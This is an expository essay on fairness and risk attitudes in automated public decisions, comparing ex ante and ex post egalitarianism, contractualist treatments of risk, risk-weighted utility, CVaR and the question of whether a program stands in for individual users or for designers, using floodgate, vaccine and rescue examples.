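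The same principle affects what society may do for losers afterwards. In one of Epstein and Segal's examples, two people toss a coin for an indivisible unit of health worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money, and a person gets a utility of 2 from one unit and 3 from both. Social welfare is the product of expected utilities, and the best plan is to toss for health and give each person one unit of money. Someone who considered only the situation after the toss would instead give both units to the loser, since 10 × 3 = 30 is more than (10 + 2) × 2 = 24. To carry out the original plan, society has to lower the loser's weight relative to the winner's, because the loser would have been better off than the winner if the coin had landed the other way.

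This answers the objection about endless tossing, but it means that two programs facing identical canals and farms may have to act differently because one has already held a draw. Such a program needs a record of past chances, and Epstein and Segal leave open when the record should begin. Ann and Bob start equal if it begins with today's storm, but they may not if it goes back to the building of the canal.

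In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) objects to the ex ante view on different grounds. Suppose climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and hurt those at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of well-being will be much worse than it would be without the change. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while knowing that the outcome will be bad.

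A numerical case from Adler and Sanchirico (2006), which Mongin and Pivato discuss, has the same structure. One policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 1 for certain. Under another, a coin toss decides which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The gamble gives each person an expected utility of 2, so an ex ante egalitarian chooses it. Yet however the coin lands, the total is the same as under the certain policy and the gap is twice as wide.

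### Judging by how people end up

The ex post view starts from the possible results. It assesses how well everyone fares in each outcome and then takes the expected value of those assessments. Fleurbaey's version uses the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome, which is the utility level that would be exactly as good for society if everyone had it. For n people a standard formula is

e = φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n)

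where φ is a function, such as the square root, that rises more and more slowly, and φ⁻¹ undoes it. With the square root, the planner averages the roots of people's utilities and squares the result.

If one farm floods, the utilities are 1 and 0. The average of their square roots is 0.5, so the equally distributed equivalent is 0.25. This is the same whichever farm floods, so the coin toss also scores 0.25. Another option, perhaps letting a little water onto both farms, might leave each owner with a utility of 0.3 for certain. It scores 0.3, so the program should choose it, even though Ann and Bob would both prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5.

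Ex post fairness can therefore override a unanimous preference. Fleurbaey squares the average at the end of the formula to try to limit this to cases where inequality is at stake. Suppose a coin decides whether both farms stay dry or both flood. Neither owner can end up worse off than the other, and both would choose this gamble over a sure 0.3. A planner who took the expected average of the roots, without squaring, would score the gamble at 0.5 and the sure option at √0.3, or about 0.55, and would overrule the owners even though inequality is not at stake. Fleurbaey's criterion scores the gamble at 0.5 and the sure option at 0.3, so it ranks the gamble higher, as the owners do.

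The criterion follows from dominance and two limited uses of the Pareto principle, one for prospects without risk and the other for prospects in which everyone shares the same fate. By dominance, a planner can replace each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent without changing how good the prospect is. Every prospect then becomes a gamble with a common fate, and under the Pareto principle the planner ranks such gambles by the expected utility that everyone shares.

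Fleurbaey defends overriding Ann and Bob because they agree only out of ignorance. If they knew how the coin would land, the loser would ask for the sure 0.3. The planner already knows that one owner will have 1 and the other 0, and an impartial planner doesn't need to know which. Many economists already discount unanimity that rests on conflicting beliefs, but Fleurbaey's argument applies even when everyone agrees about the probabilities.

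The defence is persuasive when someone has the missing information or could get it, but less so when nobody can know the result before the choice. Ann and Bob could tell the planner that they want the toss even though they understand that one of them will regret it. Respecting informed preferences is a good principle, but here the planner is overruling the preferences Ann and Bob have now in favour of informed preferences that do not exist yet.

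Fleurbaey's criterion favours keeping the flood gates shut, and by a wider margin than expected losses do. Suppose the 15 homes are among the 1,000 that a breach would destroy, and a household has a utility of 1 with its home and 0 without. Keeping the gates shut scores 0.99, because a breach would leave all the households equally badly off. Opening them leaves 985 households with a home and scores 0.985², or about 0.97. Under average utility, keeping them shut scores 0.99 and opening them scores 0.985.

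Fleurbaey accepts this implication, though readers who expect fairness to call for avoiding disasters may find it odd. Suppose two people each face a 50% risk of losing everything, and nobody else is affected. The square-root formula gives the prospect a score of 0.25 if it is certain that exactly one will lose, 0.375 if the risks are independent and 0.5 if they win or lose together. Fleurbaey thinks the wish to avoid shared catastrophes is compelling only because people imagine such catastrophes endangering later generations, whose interests the utilities should already include.

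The problem is harder when only some people take a risk. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a utility of 2, and Ann wants to swap hers for an even chance of 5 or 0. Her expected utility would rise to 2.5, and Bob would be unaffected. If Ann were the only person, she could take the gamble. When Bob is counted too, the equally distributed equivalent is about 3.33 if Ann wins and 0.5 if she loses, an average of about 1.92. That is less than the current 2, so the planner should disapprove.

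Fleurbaey proves that no inequality-averse version of the criterion avoids this. Suppose society must respect a group's wish to take a risk that all its members share, whenever everyone else faces no risk and is unaffected. Dominance then allows only a weighted sum of expected utilities. The unaffected people include the dead, so a planner who counts everyone who has ever lived would need to know how past generations fared before judging a risk to future ones. Fleurbaey replies that it is reasonable to worry, as advocates of sustainability do, about descendants ending up worse off than their ancestors. The difficulty is more immediate for an operator, because a program that uses the criterion cannot assess a risk to one district without data on all the others.

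The criterion also leaves Diamond's question unresolved, since flooding Bob's farm and tossing the coin both score 0.25. Fleurbaey sets the question aside by assuming that the utilities already include whatever matters about fairness, an approach that Broome had defended. A farmer who loses a fair draw is then slightly better off than one whom the program singled out. But the size of that difference can decide which option scores highest, and nobody knows how to measure it. If losing fairly has a utility of 0.1 instead of 0, the toss scores about 0.43 and beats even the sure 0.3.

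### Giving weight to both

Gajdos and Maurin (2004) study rules that combine an ex ante score for fair chances with an ex post score for fair results. The table below compares an equal mix of the two with other rules. The ex ante column applies the square-root formula to expected utilities, and Fleurbaey's criterion applies it to each outcome.

| Prospect | Average expected utility | Ex ante | Fleurbaey's criterion | Half-and-half mix |
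|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood Bob's farm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin for which farm floods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Sure 0.3 for both owners | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toss a coin for whether both farms flood or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the mix ranks the coin for one farm above flooding Bob's farm and below the coin for both farms. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler reached the same ordering in 1997 with a different method. They take a set of weightings over people and events, calculate a prospect's weighted average under each, and score the prospect by the lowest average. Mongin and Pivato work through an example with four weightings, in which the coin for both farms scores 0.5, the coin for one farm 0.4 and flooding Bob's farm 0.3. Mongin and Pivato add that it is unclear how to choose the weightings or what they mean.

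Fleurbaey objects that mixtures combine the faults of the rules they mix, and the table supports him. The mix ranks the coin toss for one farm above the sure 0.3, although both possible results of the toss are worse by the square-root formula (0.25 against 0.3). It would also rank a sure 0.4 for both owners above the toss, although both owners would prefer the toss. But anyone who agrees with that second ranking, and also prefers tossing a coin to choosing the loser directly, already conflicts with both dominance and the Pareto principle, whatever formula the planner uses. Someone who holds both views therefore has little reason to reject the mix for having the same conflicts.

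In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) apply the Pareto principle to society's choices instead of its preferences. In their model, both individual and social choices are probabilistic, and if everyone would choose A more often than B, society must too. They use this to justify judging a price change by its effect on the median consumer, or on the consumer at another point in the distribution, instead of by its average effect. The method does not require comparing how strongly different people feel. But the median alone is a poor guide to fairness, because it does not show how badly the worst-hit people fare.

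### Justifying a risk to each person

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute within contractualism. According to this theory, due mainly to T. M. Scanlon, an action is right if it can be justified to each person. The version at issue does not allow small complaints to add up. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains that it requires saving one person from death over sparing any number of people a mild headache. It is less clear what someone can complain about when an action only creates a risk of harm.

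The standard test case comes from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless the authorities produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

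An ex post contractualist looks for the worst complaint that anyone will have in the end. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and at least one is practically certain to. That child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so the authorities should choose Vaccine 1. Vaccines 2 and 3 are about equally bad on this view.

Frick takes the ex ante view and discounts each complaint by the improbability of the harm. Suppose a healthy life has a utility of 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Each child's expected utility is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2. If there were only one child, any parent would choose Vaccine 2, and Frick treats the case of a million children as the same choice made a million times. If the authorities choose Vaccine 2, they can tell each child, whatever happens, that they did what was best for that child given what they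 knew. They could not say this to the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 would fail, so Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last.

Fleurbaey's criterion, although ex post, also favours Vaccine 2. With the square-root formula, Vaccine 2 scores about 9.98 and Vaccine 1 scores 8. The ex post contractualist rejects Vaccine 2 because of the ban on adding up different people's complaints. Looking at final results alone would not be enough to rule it out.

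Rüger challenges Frick's view by changing what the authorities know. Suppose they have tested the children and found exactly 1,000 whom Vaccine 3 cannot help, but a computer failure has erased the record of which children they are. Each child again has a 99.9% chance, so Frick's reasoning permits the vaccine. Rüger finds this implausible, since the same number of children are doomed as before.

In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes a bystander choose whether the villain shoots at one box or the other 25. The one box is made of ordinary glass, and the shot would kill the person inside. The other 25 are made of heavy glass, which would deflect the bullets but leave the occupants disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that the bystander should save Zeta. If the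 boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others, so the ex ante view permits the bystander to choose the fatal shot. Rüger concludes that the ex ante view allows small harms to be added up, which contractualists wanted to rule out.

This matters for programs because they can often find out more. An operator could make a harmful policy permissible by choosing not to look up who will suffer from it. Frick accepts ignorance as an excuse only when finding out would cost more than can justifiably be required. This restriction is sensible, but it is very demanding when a database query costs almost nothing.

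The ex post view is hard to reconcile with ordinary life. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles that truly avoid aggregation work only in a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if extended to everyday conduct that carries some risk to others. Enough driving, for example, is sure to kill someone. Scanlon once held the ex post view but has changed his position, crediting Frick's work. Rüger still recommends an amended ex post view.

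*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes a third option, discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by risk relative to what the decision-maker knows. On this proposal the lost test results should make no difference, because the children's genes have already settled who will die. But Rüger had doubted that objective chances exist. If everything that happens is already fixed, every objective chance is 0 or 1, and the proposal gives the same answers as the ex post view.

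People also differ in how much risk they will accept for a given benefit. In *Contractualism and risk preferences*, Scharding (2021) argues that some people could therefore reasonably reject a risk threshold that others would accept, and defends a form of contractualism that adjusts for these differences.

The dispute also affects whether victims are owed compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) argues that ex ante contractualism often cannot explain why people injured by everyday, socially beneficial activities should be compensated. If an operator owes Bob only a fair chance, it owes him nothing more after a fair coin toss, even if he loses. An operator that uses lotteries and also compensates the losers is relying on both views.

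## How much caution a social decision should show

Keeping the floodgates shut loses 10 homes on average and opening them loses 15. Many planners would still open them, and they could have either of two reasons.

A planner might think that each additional loss does more harm than the last. Neighbours can take in a family whose home floods, but few are left to help when 1,000 homes flood. The planner can then open the gates and still maximize expected utility. Gains work in a similar way, since each further dollar may do a person less good than the last.

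Another planner might think that losing 1,000 homes is 1,000 times as bad as losing one, and still refuse the gamble because of how badly it could end. This is pure risk aversion, in which the spread of outcomes itself counts against an option. Expected utility theory rules it out if utility measures value, because then only the average value matters. If utility only represents preferences, both planners can have the same curved utility function.

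Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue for separating how much a person values an outcome from that person's attitude to risk. In one of their examples, Kate likes the food at a popular restaurant but won't risk being turned away, while Tate dislikes the food, so both book somewhere else. A program that stored a single number for each of them would treat them alike, and would keep booking Kate somewhere else even after the popular restaurant started taking reservations.

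### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that no utility function can fit. People choose first between A and B, then between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

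Most people choose A and D. For someone who maximizes expected utility, choosing A over B means that

0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u($0)

Choosing D over C implies the reverse inequality. No utility function for money can satisfy both inequalities, however quickly it flattens out, so the first kind of caution does not explain the pattern.

Choosing A and D violates the independence axiom. A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, so under the axiom anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D. One defence of these choices is that ending up with nothing feels worse after turning down a certain $1 million. This makes the choices consistent with expected utility only if the utility of an outcome can depend on what else the person could have had.

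Caution is common in simpler choices too. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the stakes. But these results don't establish how cautious a planner should be, because people's caution changes with the wording of the choice. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programs to fight an epidemic threatening 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of participants chose the certain program when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22% did when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

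### Two formulas for caution

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a theory that permits the Allais choices. Risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

The outcomes are ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the formula weights each uncertain improvement by less than its probability, so the decision-maker is risk averse.

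Buchak applies the formula to someone choosing between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with a 20% chance of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, slightly better than the job. With r(p) = p², it scores only

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001

The same function fits the Allais choices if, for example, $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million. If the utility of $1 million is 1, A scores 1 and B about 0.99, while C scores 0.0121 and D scores 0.02.

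Suppose each home lost at the dam has a utility of −1. Keeping the gates closed loses 1,000 homes at worst and has a 99% chance of losing none, so it scores −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 = −19.9. Opening them scores −15, which is higher, so the program should open the gates.

Engineers and financial analysts more often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst given share of cases. For a loss L and a share α, the formula is

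CVaR = the minimum over t of [t + E(max(L − t, 0))/α]

where E stands for the expected value. The worst 5% of cases after holding consist of the 1% in which the dam breaks and another 4% in which nothing happens. The average loss is therefore 0.01 × 1,000/0.05 = 200 homes, against 15 for opening.

Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, set out another way to read CVaR. It equals the highest expected loss that results if someone may redistribute the probabilities, as long as none grows by more than a factor of 1/α. With a share of 5% the factor is 20, so CVaR treats the 1% chance of a breach as if it were 20%. This connects CVaR to the worst-case rules for unknown probabilities. It also makes different degrees of caution easy to compare:

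| Rule | Loss from holding | Loss from opening | Weight given to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 15 | 1% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 19.9 | 15 | 1.99% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 200 | 15 | 20% |
| Worst case only | 1,000 | 15 | 100% |

Any rule that gives a breach a weight above 1.5% leads to opening the gates. Mild caution is enough, such as replacing p² with p raised to a power just over 1.5, or using CVaR with any share below two-thirds.

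CVaR doesn't reflect differences among the better 95% of cases, and it is the same for a 1% chance of losing 1,000 homes as for a 5% chance of losing 200. Plain value at risk is worse because it measures only the loss that a program will exceed in no more than 5% of cases, which is zero for holding.

### Arguments for risk neutrality

Anyone who accepts the independence axiom must reject pure risk aversion. The argument for the axiom is that what two options have in common gives no reason to prefer either. Buchak denies that this settles how to combine the values of possible outcomes. She argues that averaging them is one way to do it, and that how much a good outcome matters may depend on how good the other possible outcomes are.

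A second argument splits the same choice into two stages for the person for whom A scores 1 and B scores 0.99. Chance first settles the part that A and B share. With a probability of 89%, the person receives $1 million and has nothing to decide. Otherwise, they choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble now scores about 1.65 and the certain million scores 1, so they will take the gamble. Before the first stage, however, planning to gamble amounts to choosing B, which they rank below A, so they would pay a small fee to commit themselves to A. By their own preferences the fee is wasted, because they could have had A without it by taking the certain million when the choice came.

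A planner who can stick to a plan avoids the fee, and software does this better than people do. But to stick to the plan, the program must at some point choose an option that its own formula ranks below another. If an operator restarts the program halfway through without a record of the plan, it will make a different decision.

The most direct argument for neutrality in public decisions is that every life, or every home, counts equally. A program that opens the gates to avoid a large loss loses five more homes on average, and each of those is a loss to some household. Over many independent storms, this caution is nearly certain to result in more homes lost overall, although whether repetition removes the case for caution depends on whose point of view the program takes. Equal value doesn't settle the matter by itself, since the purely risk-averse planner accepts it too, but that planner has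 to explain why avoiding the large loss justifies losing the five extra homes.

Caution also causes trouble when a planner combines it with concern for the worse-off. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, examines a society that gives a weight of ¾ to the worse-off of two people and ¼ to the better-off, and likewise to the worse and the better of two equally likely outcomes. These are the weights that r(p) = p² produces. A coin toss decides the outcome of three prospects for Cat and Dan:

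| Prospect | Heads (Cat, Dan) | Tails (Cat, Dan) | Social score: heads, tails | Personal score: Cat, Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 |

If society scores each outcome first and then applies its caution to the results, C gets 32 and D gets 31.5, so society chooses C even though Cat and Dan both prefer D. It is avoiding a risk that neither of them bears. If society scores each person's prospect first, D gets 31.5 and E gets 32, so society chooses E even though D gives a better distribution however the coin lands.

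Nebel points out that a society using the second method would refuse to learn the result of the toss, even for free. It would refuse because it ranks D below E before seeing the result, but would choose D after seeing it, whichever way the coin landed. A program using this method could therefore switch off a sensor that costs nothing to run. Nebel proves more generally that a planner cannot always respect both unanimous preferences and dominance once the weight of an outcome depends on how good the other outcomes are.

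### Choosing for strangers

Buchak's argument for caution begins with an acquaintance who has hurt a shoulder. The injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. A person could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves. But someone choosing for an acquaintance, without knowing what risks the acquaintance would take, should choose ice.

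Someone choosing for a stranger can't rely on the majority's attitude to risk in the way they can rely on its other preferences. They may buy the ice cream flavour most people like, but they shouldn't apply heat just because most people would risk it, if a sizeable minority would refuse. Buchak concludes that anyone choosing for another person should adopt the most cautious attitude within reason, unless they know that the person's own attitude differs. "Within reason" excludes maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, so heat would be the right choice if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely.

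Buchak then places this rule behind the veil of ignorance. Each party has an equal chance of being anyone, like Harsanyi's observer, but maximizes risk-weighted expected utility with the most cautious reasonable r. The resulting social rule gives people more weight the lower they rank but ignores no one, so it falls between Harsanyi's average and Rawls's maximin. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to Buchak's reliance on Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances.

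The shoulder example is convincing, but it concerns one person who bears every possible result. At the dam, if the 15 homes are among the 1,000, a household that doesn't know which home it has is in the position of Harsanyi's observer. It is safer with the gates shut, however cautious it is, so caution on behalf of each household favors keeping them shut. That choice looks reckless only to a planner who treats the town's total loss as a single gamble. Buchak's argument therefore supports caution about what may happen to each person, but a planner who wants to avoid large total losses needs another reason.

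Precautionary principles are one possible guide to how much caution to show. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That is sensible advice against waiting for proof, but it doesn't determine how much to give up for safety. Stronger versions forbid any action that might cause serious harm. In the dam example they forbid both options, since opening the gates certainly destroys homes and holding them shut might. To be usable, such a principle needs a threshold for how bad or how likely a harm must be, and that threshold sets the level of caution, as r or α does in the formulas.

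### Large disasters and equal risks

Catastrophe aversion means preferring less spread in total deaths or losses when the expected total is the same. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney showed that it conflicts with the wish to share risks equally.

Suppose two people face independent risks of death of ½ and ¼. The chance that both die is ½ × ¼ = 8/64, and the chance that neither dies is 24/64. If a planner equalizes the risks at ⅜ each, the expected number of deaths stays at ¾. But the chance that both die rises to ⅜ × ⅜ = 9/64, and the chance that neither dies rises to 25/64. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so equalizing two independent risks without changing their sum always makes a double death more likely. A planner who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and wants risks shared equally must therefore prefer more spread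 in that number.

Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent, which they seldom are in a flood. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, keep both risks at ⅜ and change how they are connected. If the two people never die in the same event, the chance of a double death falls to zero, and the planner gets equal risks and a lower chance of catastrophe. If they always die together, the chance of a double death is ⅜.

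Engineers can avoid the conflict between equal risks and a smaller worst case if the risks are independent. Suppose the 1,000 homes stood behind ten separate dams, 100 behind each, and every dam had an independent 1% chance of failing. Each household's risk would still be 1% and the expected loss 10 homes, but all 1,000 would be lost only if all ten dams failed at once. A program that controls several gates can sometimes achieve something similar by not putting the same strain on all of them. At a single dam, it has to choose between equal risks and a smaller worst case.

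It is unclear whether the public wants planners to be catastrophe averse. A survey reported in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) suggested that most people are catastrophe averse, at least for the kind of choice it tested. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed later research from psychology and economics and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. The disagreement may arise partly because people who think in terms of deaths tend to gamble, as in the epidemic experiment. Since public opinion is too unsettled to justify catastrophe aversion, a designer who builds it in should justify it by the extra harm that large disasters do, such as the collapse of local services, and include that harm in the utilities.

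### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Risk neutrality is awkward at the other extreme because it can favor a tiny chance of a huge benefit over a certain one. Suppose a program can save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion, counting future generations. The gamble saves 10,000 lives on average, so a risk-neutral program takes it and almost certainly saves nobody. If there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be, a risk-neutral program will give up any certain benefit for a large enough prize, however small the chance of winning it.

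Pure risk aversion reduces the influence of remote possibilities only when they are gains. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize has a weight of one in a billion billion, so the prize would have to be far larger to affect the decision. But the same function roughly doubles the weight of a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and CVaR for the worst 5% of outcomes multiplies it by 20. A remote chance of disaster is therefore more likely to determine the choice of a risk-averse program than that of a risk-neutral one.

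Clatterbuck and colleagues note that some philosophers would ignore sufficiently small probabilities. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one possibility. A program that ignores one-in-a-million risks could neglect each of 1,000 dams with that risk of failure, even though the chance that at least one fails is about 0.1%. It would have to apply the threshold to the whole system of dams. Another solution is to cap utility, so that beyond some point further lives add almost nothing. This keeps vast outcomes from dominating the decision, but if the cap applies at the scale of billions of lives, the program would treat losing two billion people as barely worse than losing one billion.

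For most public systems, a more practical objection to following such calculations is that nobody can check an estimate of one in a billion against experience, and the model behind it is usually much more likely than that to be wrong. A designer can reasonably require independent evidence for any remote scenario before letting it change a decision.

### Learning a cautious policy from data

Outcomes that are less remote are also hard to learn about, and caution makes a program depend on them. Burgh and Melo quantify this difficulty for treatment allocation, the problem of choosing who should receive something such as a medicine, job training or a college subsidy. Standard methods choose the policy with the highest average welfare. Burgh and Melo instead apply CVaR or a related measure to the spread of welfare across people. The worst 25% are then the worst-off quarter of the population, and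 chance plays no part in the ranking.

Burgh and Melo test the method on records of 3,010 young American men, measuring welfare by their hourly wages in 1976. The planner can subsidize college for at most half of them. People who would gain more from college are also more likely to go, so simply comparing graduates with others would be misleading. They correct for this by using whether a man grew up in a county with a four-year college, which affects who attends.

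| | Highest average | Best result for the worst-off quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average log wage, everyone | 6.888 | 6.812 |
| Average log wage, worst-off quarter | 6.277 | 6.448 |
| Share of Black men subsidized | 83% | 99.9% |
| Share of other men subsidized | 40% | 35% |

The cautious policy lowers the typical wage by about 7% but raises it by about 19% in the worst-off quarter. The formula does not include race, but the policy moves subsidies towards Black men because their predicted wages without college are lower. The exact figures are not very reliable, because college proximity predicts attendance only weakly in these data and the estimate that sets the scale of the gains implies that finishing college quadruples a man's wage.

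A planner who doesn't correct for who chooses college identifies much the same people as badly off, but the estimates of who would gain are almost unrelated to the corrected ones. As a result, the cautious policies with and without the correction treat about a quarter of the men differently. In a second dataset, on job training, caution made no difference to the policy. This can happen when one policy's distribution of welfare is better by every cautious measure of this kind, including the plain average. The planner then doesn't have to decide how cautious to be.

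When the choice does matter, greater caution needs more data. Burgh and Melo derive an upper limit on how far a policy learned from a sample can fall short of the best available one. For CVaR, this limit grows in proportion to 1/α, so it is four times the risk-neutral limit for the worst-off quarter and 20 times for the worst-off 5%. The limit grows because fewer records affect the result. The derivation assumes that the planner knows how each kind of person would fare under each policy, so the shortfall could be larger in practice.

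## One choice or thousands: whose point of view the program takes

How cautious a program should be also depends on how many of its decisions count as one choice. An engineer in charge of a dam may face a dangerous storm once in a career. A company that sells software for flood gates decides in advance how the gates will operate in every such storm, at every dam that uses its product. Thoma uses the term "low-level agents" for people like the engineer, who use the program or would otherwise have made the choice themselves. Designers and regulators, who can control many copies of a program at once, are high-level agents. The moral proxy problem is the question of whether the program stands in for low-level or high-level agents.

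In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre has a single team and two fatal accidents to choose between. At the first accident, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If every life counts equally, a risk-neutral program chooses the second accident, where the team saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects many people would choose the first even with time to think, and considers this neither irrational nor immoral.

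In the other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while a car with two passengers comes up behind in the next lane. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing both passengers. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

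Both cautious choices are examples of pure risk aversion, since every death counts as much as any other. If the program stands in for the coordinator or the driver, Thoma argues, its designers should leave room for such caution. Designers, however, are choosing for all the copies together. Thoma therefore repeats the rescue 100 times and the lane decision 100,000 times, with each case independent of the others and the program making the same choice every time:

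| | Always the cautious choice | Always the risk-neutral choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rescues | 100 people saved for certain | 150 saved on average, with a 0.04% chance of fewer than 100 |
| 100,000 lane decisions | 300 deaths on average, with a 0.14% chance of fewer than 250 | 200 deaths on average, with a 0.7% chance of more than 250 |

(Thoma gives two of these probabilities as "less than 0.5%" and "less than 0.1%", but the differences don't affect the argument.) A designer who insisted on the cautious choice would almost certainly save fewer people. Thoma concludes that caution is permissible from the low-level point of view, but that each individual choice must be risk neutral from the high-level one.

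Someone who refuses a gamble once but accepts it 100 times may seem inconsistent. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1963 that this pattern is hard to reconcile with expected utility. If a person would refuse the 100th gamble however the first 99 turned out, adding it makes the whole series worse. The same is true of the 99th gamble, and so on back to the first. Thoma replies that nobody in these cases has to be inconsistent, because the coordinator faces one choice and the designer faces the series.

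### How many repetitions it takes

Thoma also considers a version of the rescue case with only a 34% chance of saving three people, to make caution look more reasonable. The second accident still has the higher average, but only slightly, at 1.02 people saved. Over 100 repetitions, a risk-neutral program has a 46% chance of saving fewer people than a cautious one.

The risk-neutral program does better only if more than a third of its rescues succeed. Over n rescues, the expected number of successes exceeds n/3 by about 0.0067n, while the standard deviation of that number is about 0.474√n. To be 99% sure of doing better, the program needs a margin of 2.33 standard deviations:

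0.0067n = 2.33 × 0.474√n, so n is about 27,000

A rescue service is unlikely to face this choice 27,000 times, so the repetition argument is weakest in the rescue version, which is also where caution is easiest to defend.

The flood gates give a similar result. Suppose 1,000 dams use the same program, and each has an independent 1% chance of a breach if its gates stay shut. Opening all the gates destroys 15,000 homes for certain. Holding destroys 10,000 on average, but in just under 5% of cases it destroys more than opening would. A planner who compares average losses in the worst 5% of cases would still open the gates, because holding destroys about 17,000 homes on average in those cases. With about 2,000 dams, this planner would begin to favour holding. Repetition reduces the downside of being risk neutral, but the number of repetitions needed depends on how cautious the planner is.

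Repetition can also change how much risk users want to take for themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse it once but accept 100 such bets, which have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. If software lets people make far more decisions of the same kind, even cautious users may want it to be almost risk-neutral.

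### When the dams fail together

All these figures assume that the cases are independent, as Thoma notes. Rescues on different days may well be independent, but a single storm can strike every dam in a region. In the extreme case, holding has a 1% chance of destroying a million homes and a 99% chance of destroying none. This is the original gamble with every loss multiplied by 1,000, so having many dams does not reduce the risk. A planner cautious enough to open the gates of one dam has the same reason to open the gates of all of them.

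Most real cases are in between. For n dams, the standard deviation of the average loss per dam is

σ√(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))

where σ is the standard deviation for one dam, about 99 homes if the gates stay shut, and ρ is the correlation between losses at any two dams. With 1,000 independent dams, it is about 3 homes. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 32, and adding more dams can never bring it below 31. Holding saves only 5 homes per dam on average, so even a modest correlation leaves a large chance of doing worse.

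The copies can also share a mistake about the risk. Suppose breaches are independent but the true chance is 2%, not the 1% in the program's flood model. Holding at all 1,000 dams then has about an 85% chance of doing worse than opening at all of them. Repeating the choice brings the average loss closer to what the true probability implies, which makes the harm from a wrong estimate more predictable. If 1,000 engineers made their own estimates, some of their errors might cancel out.

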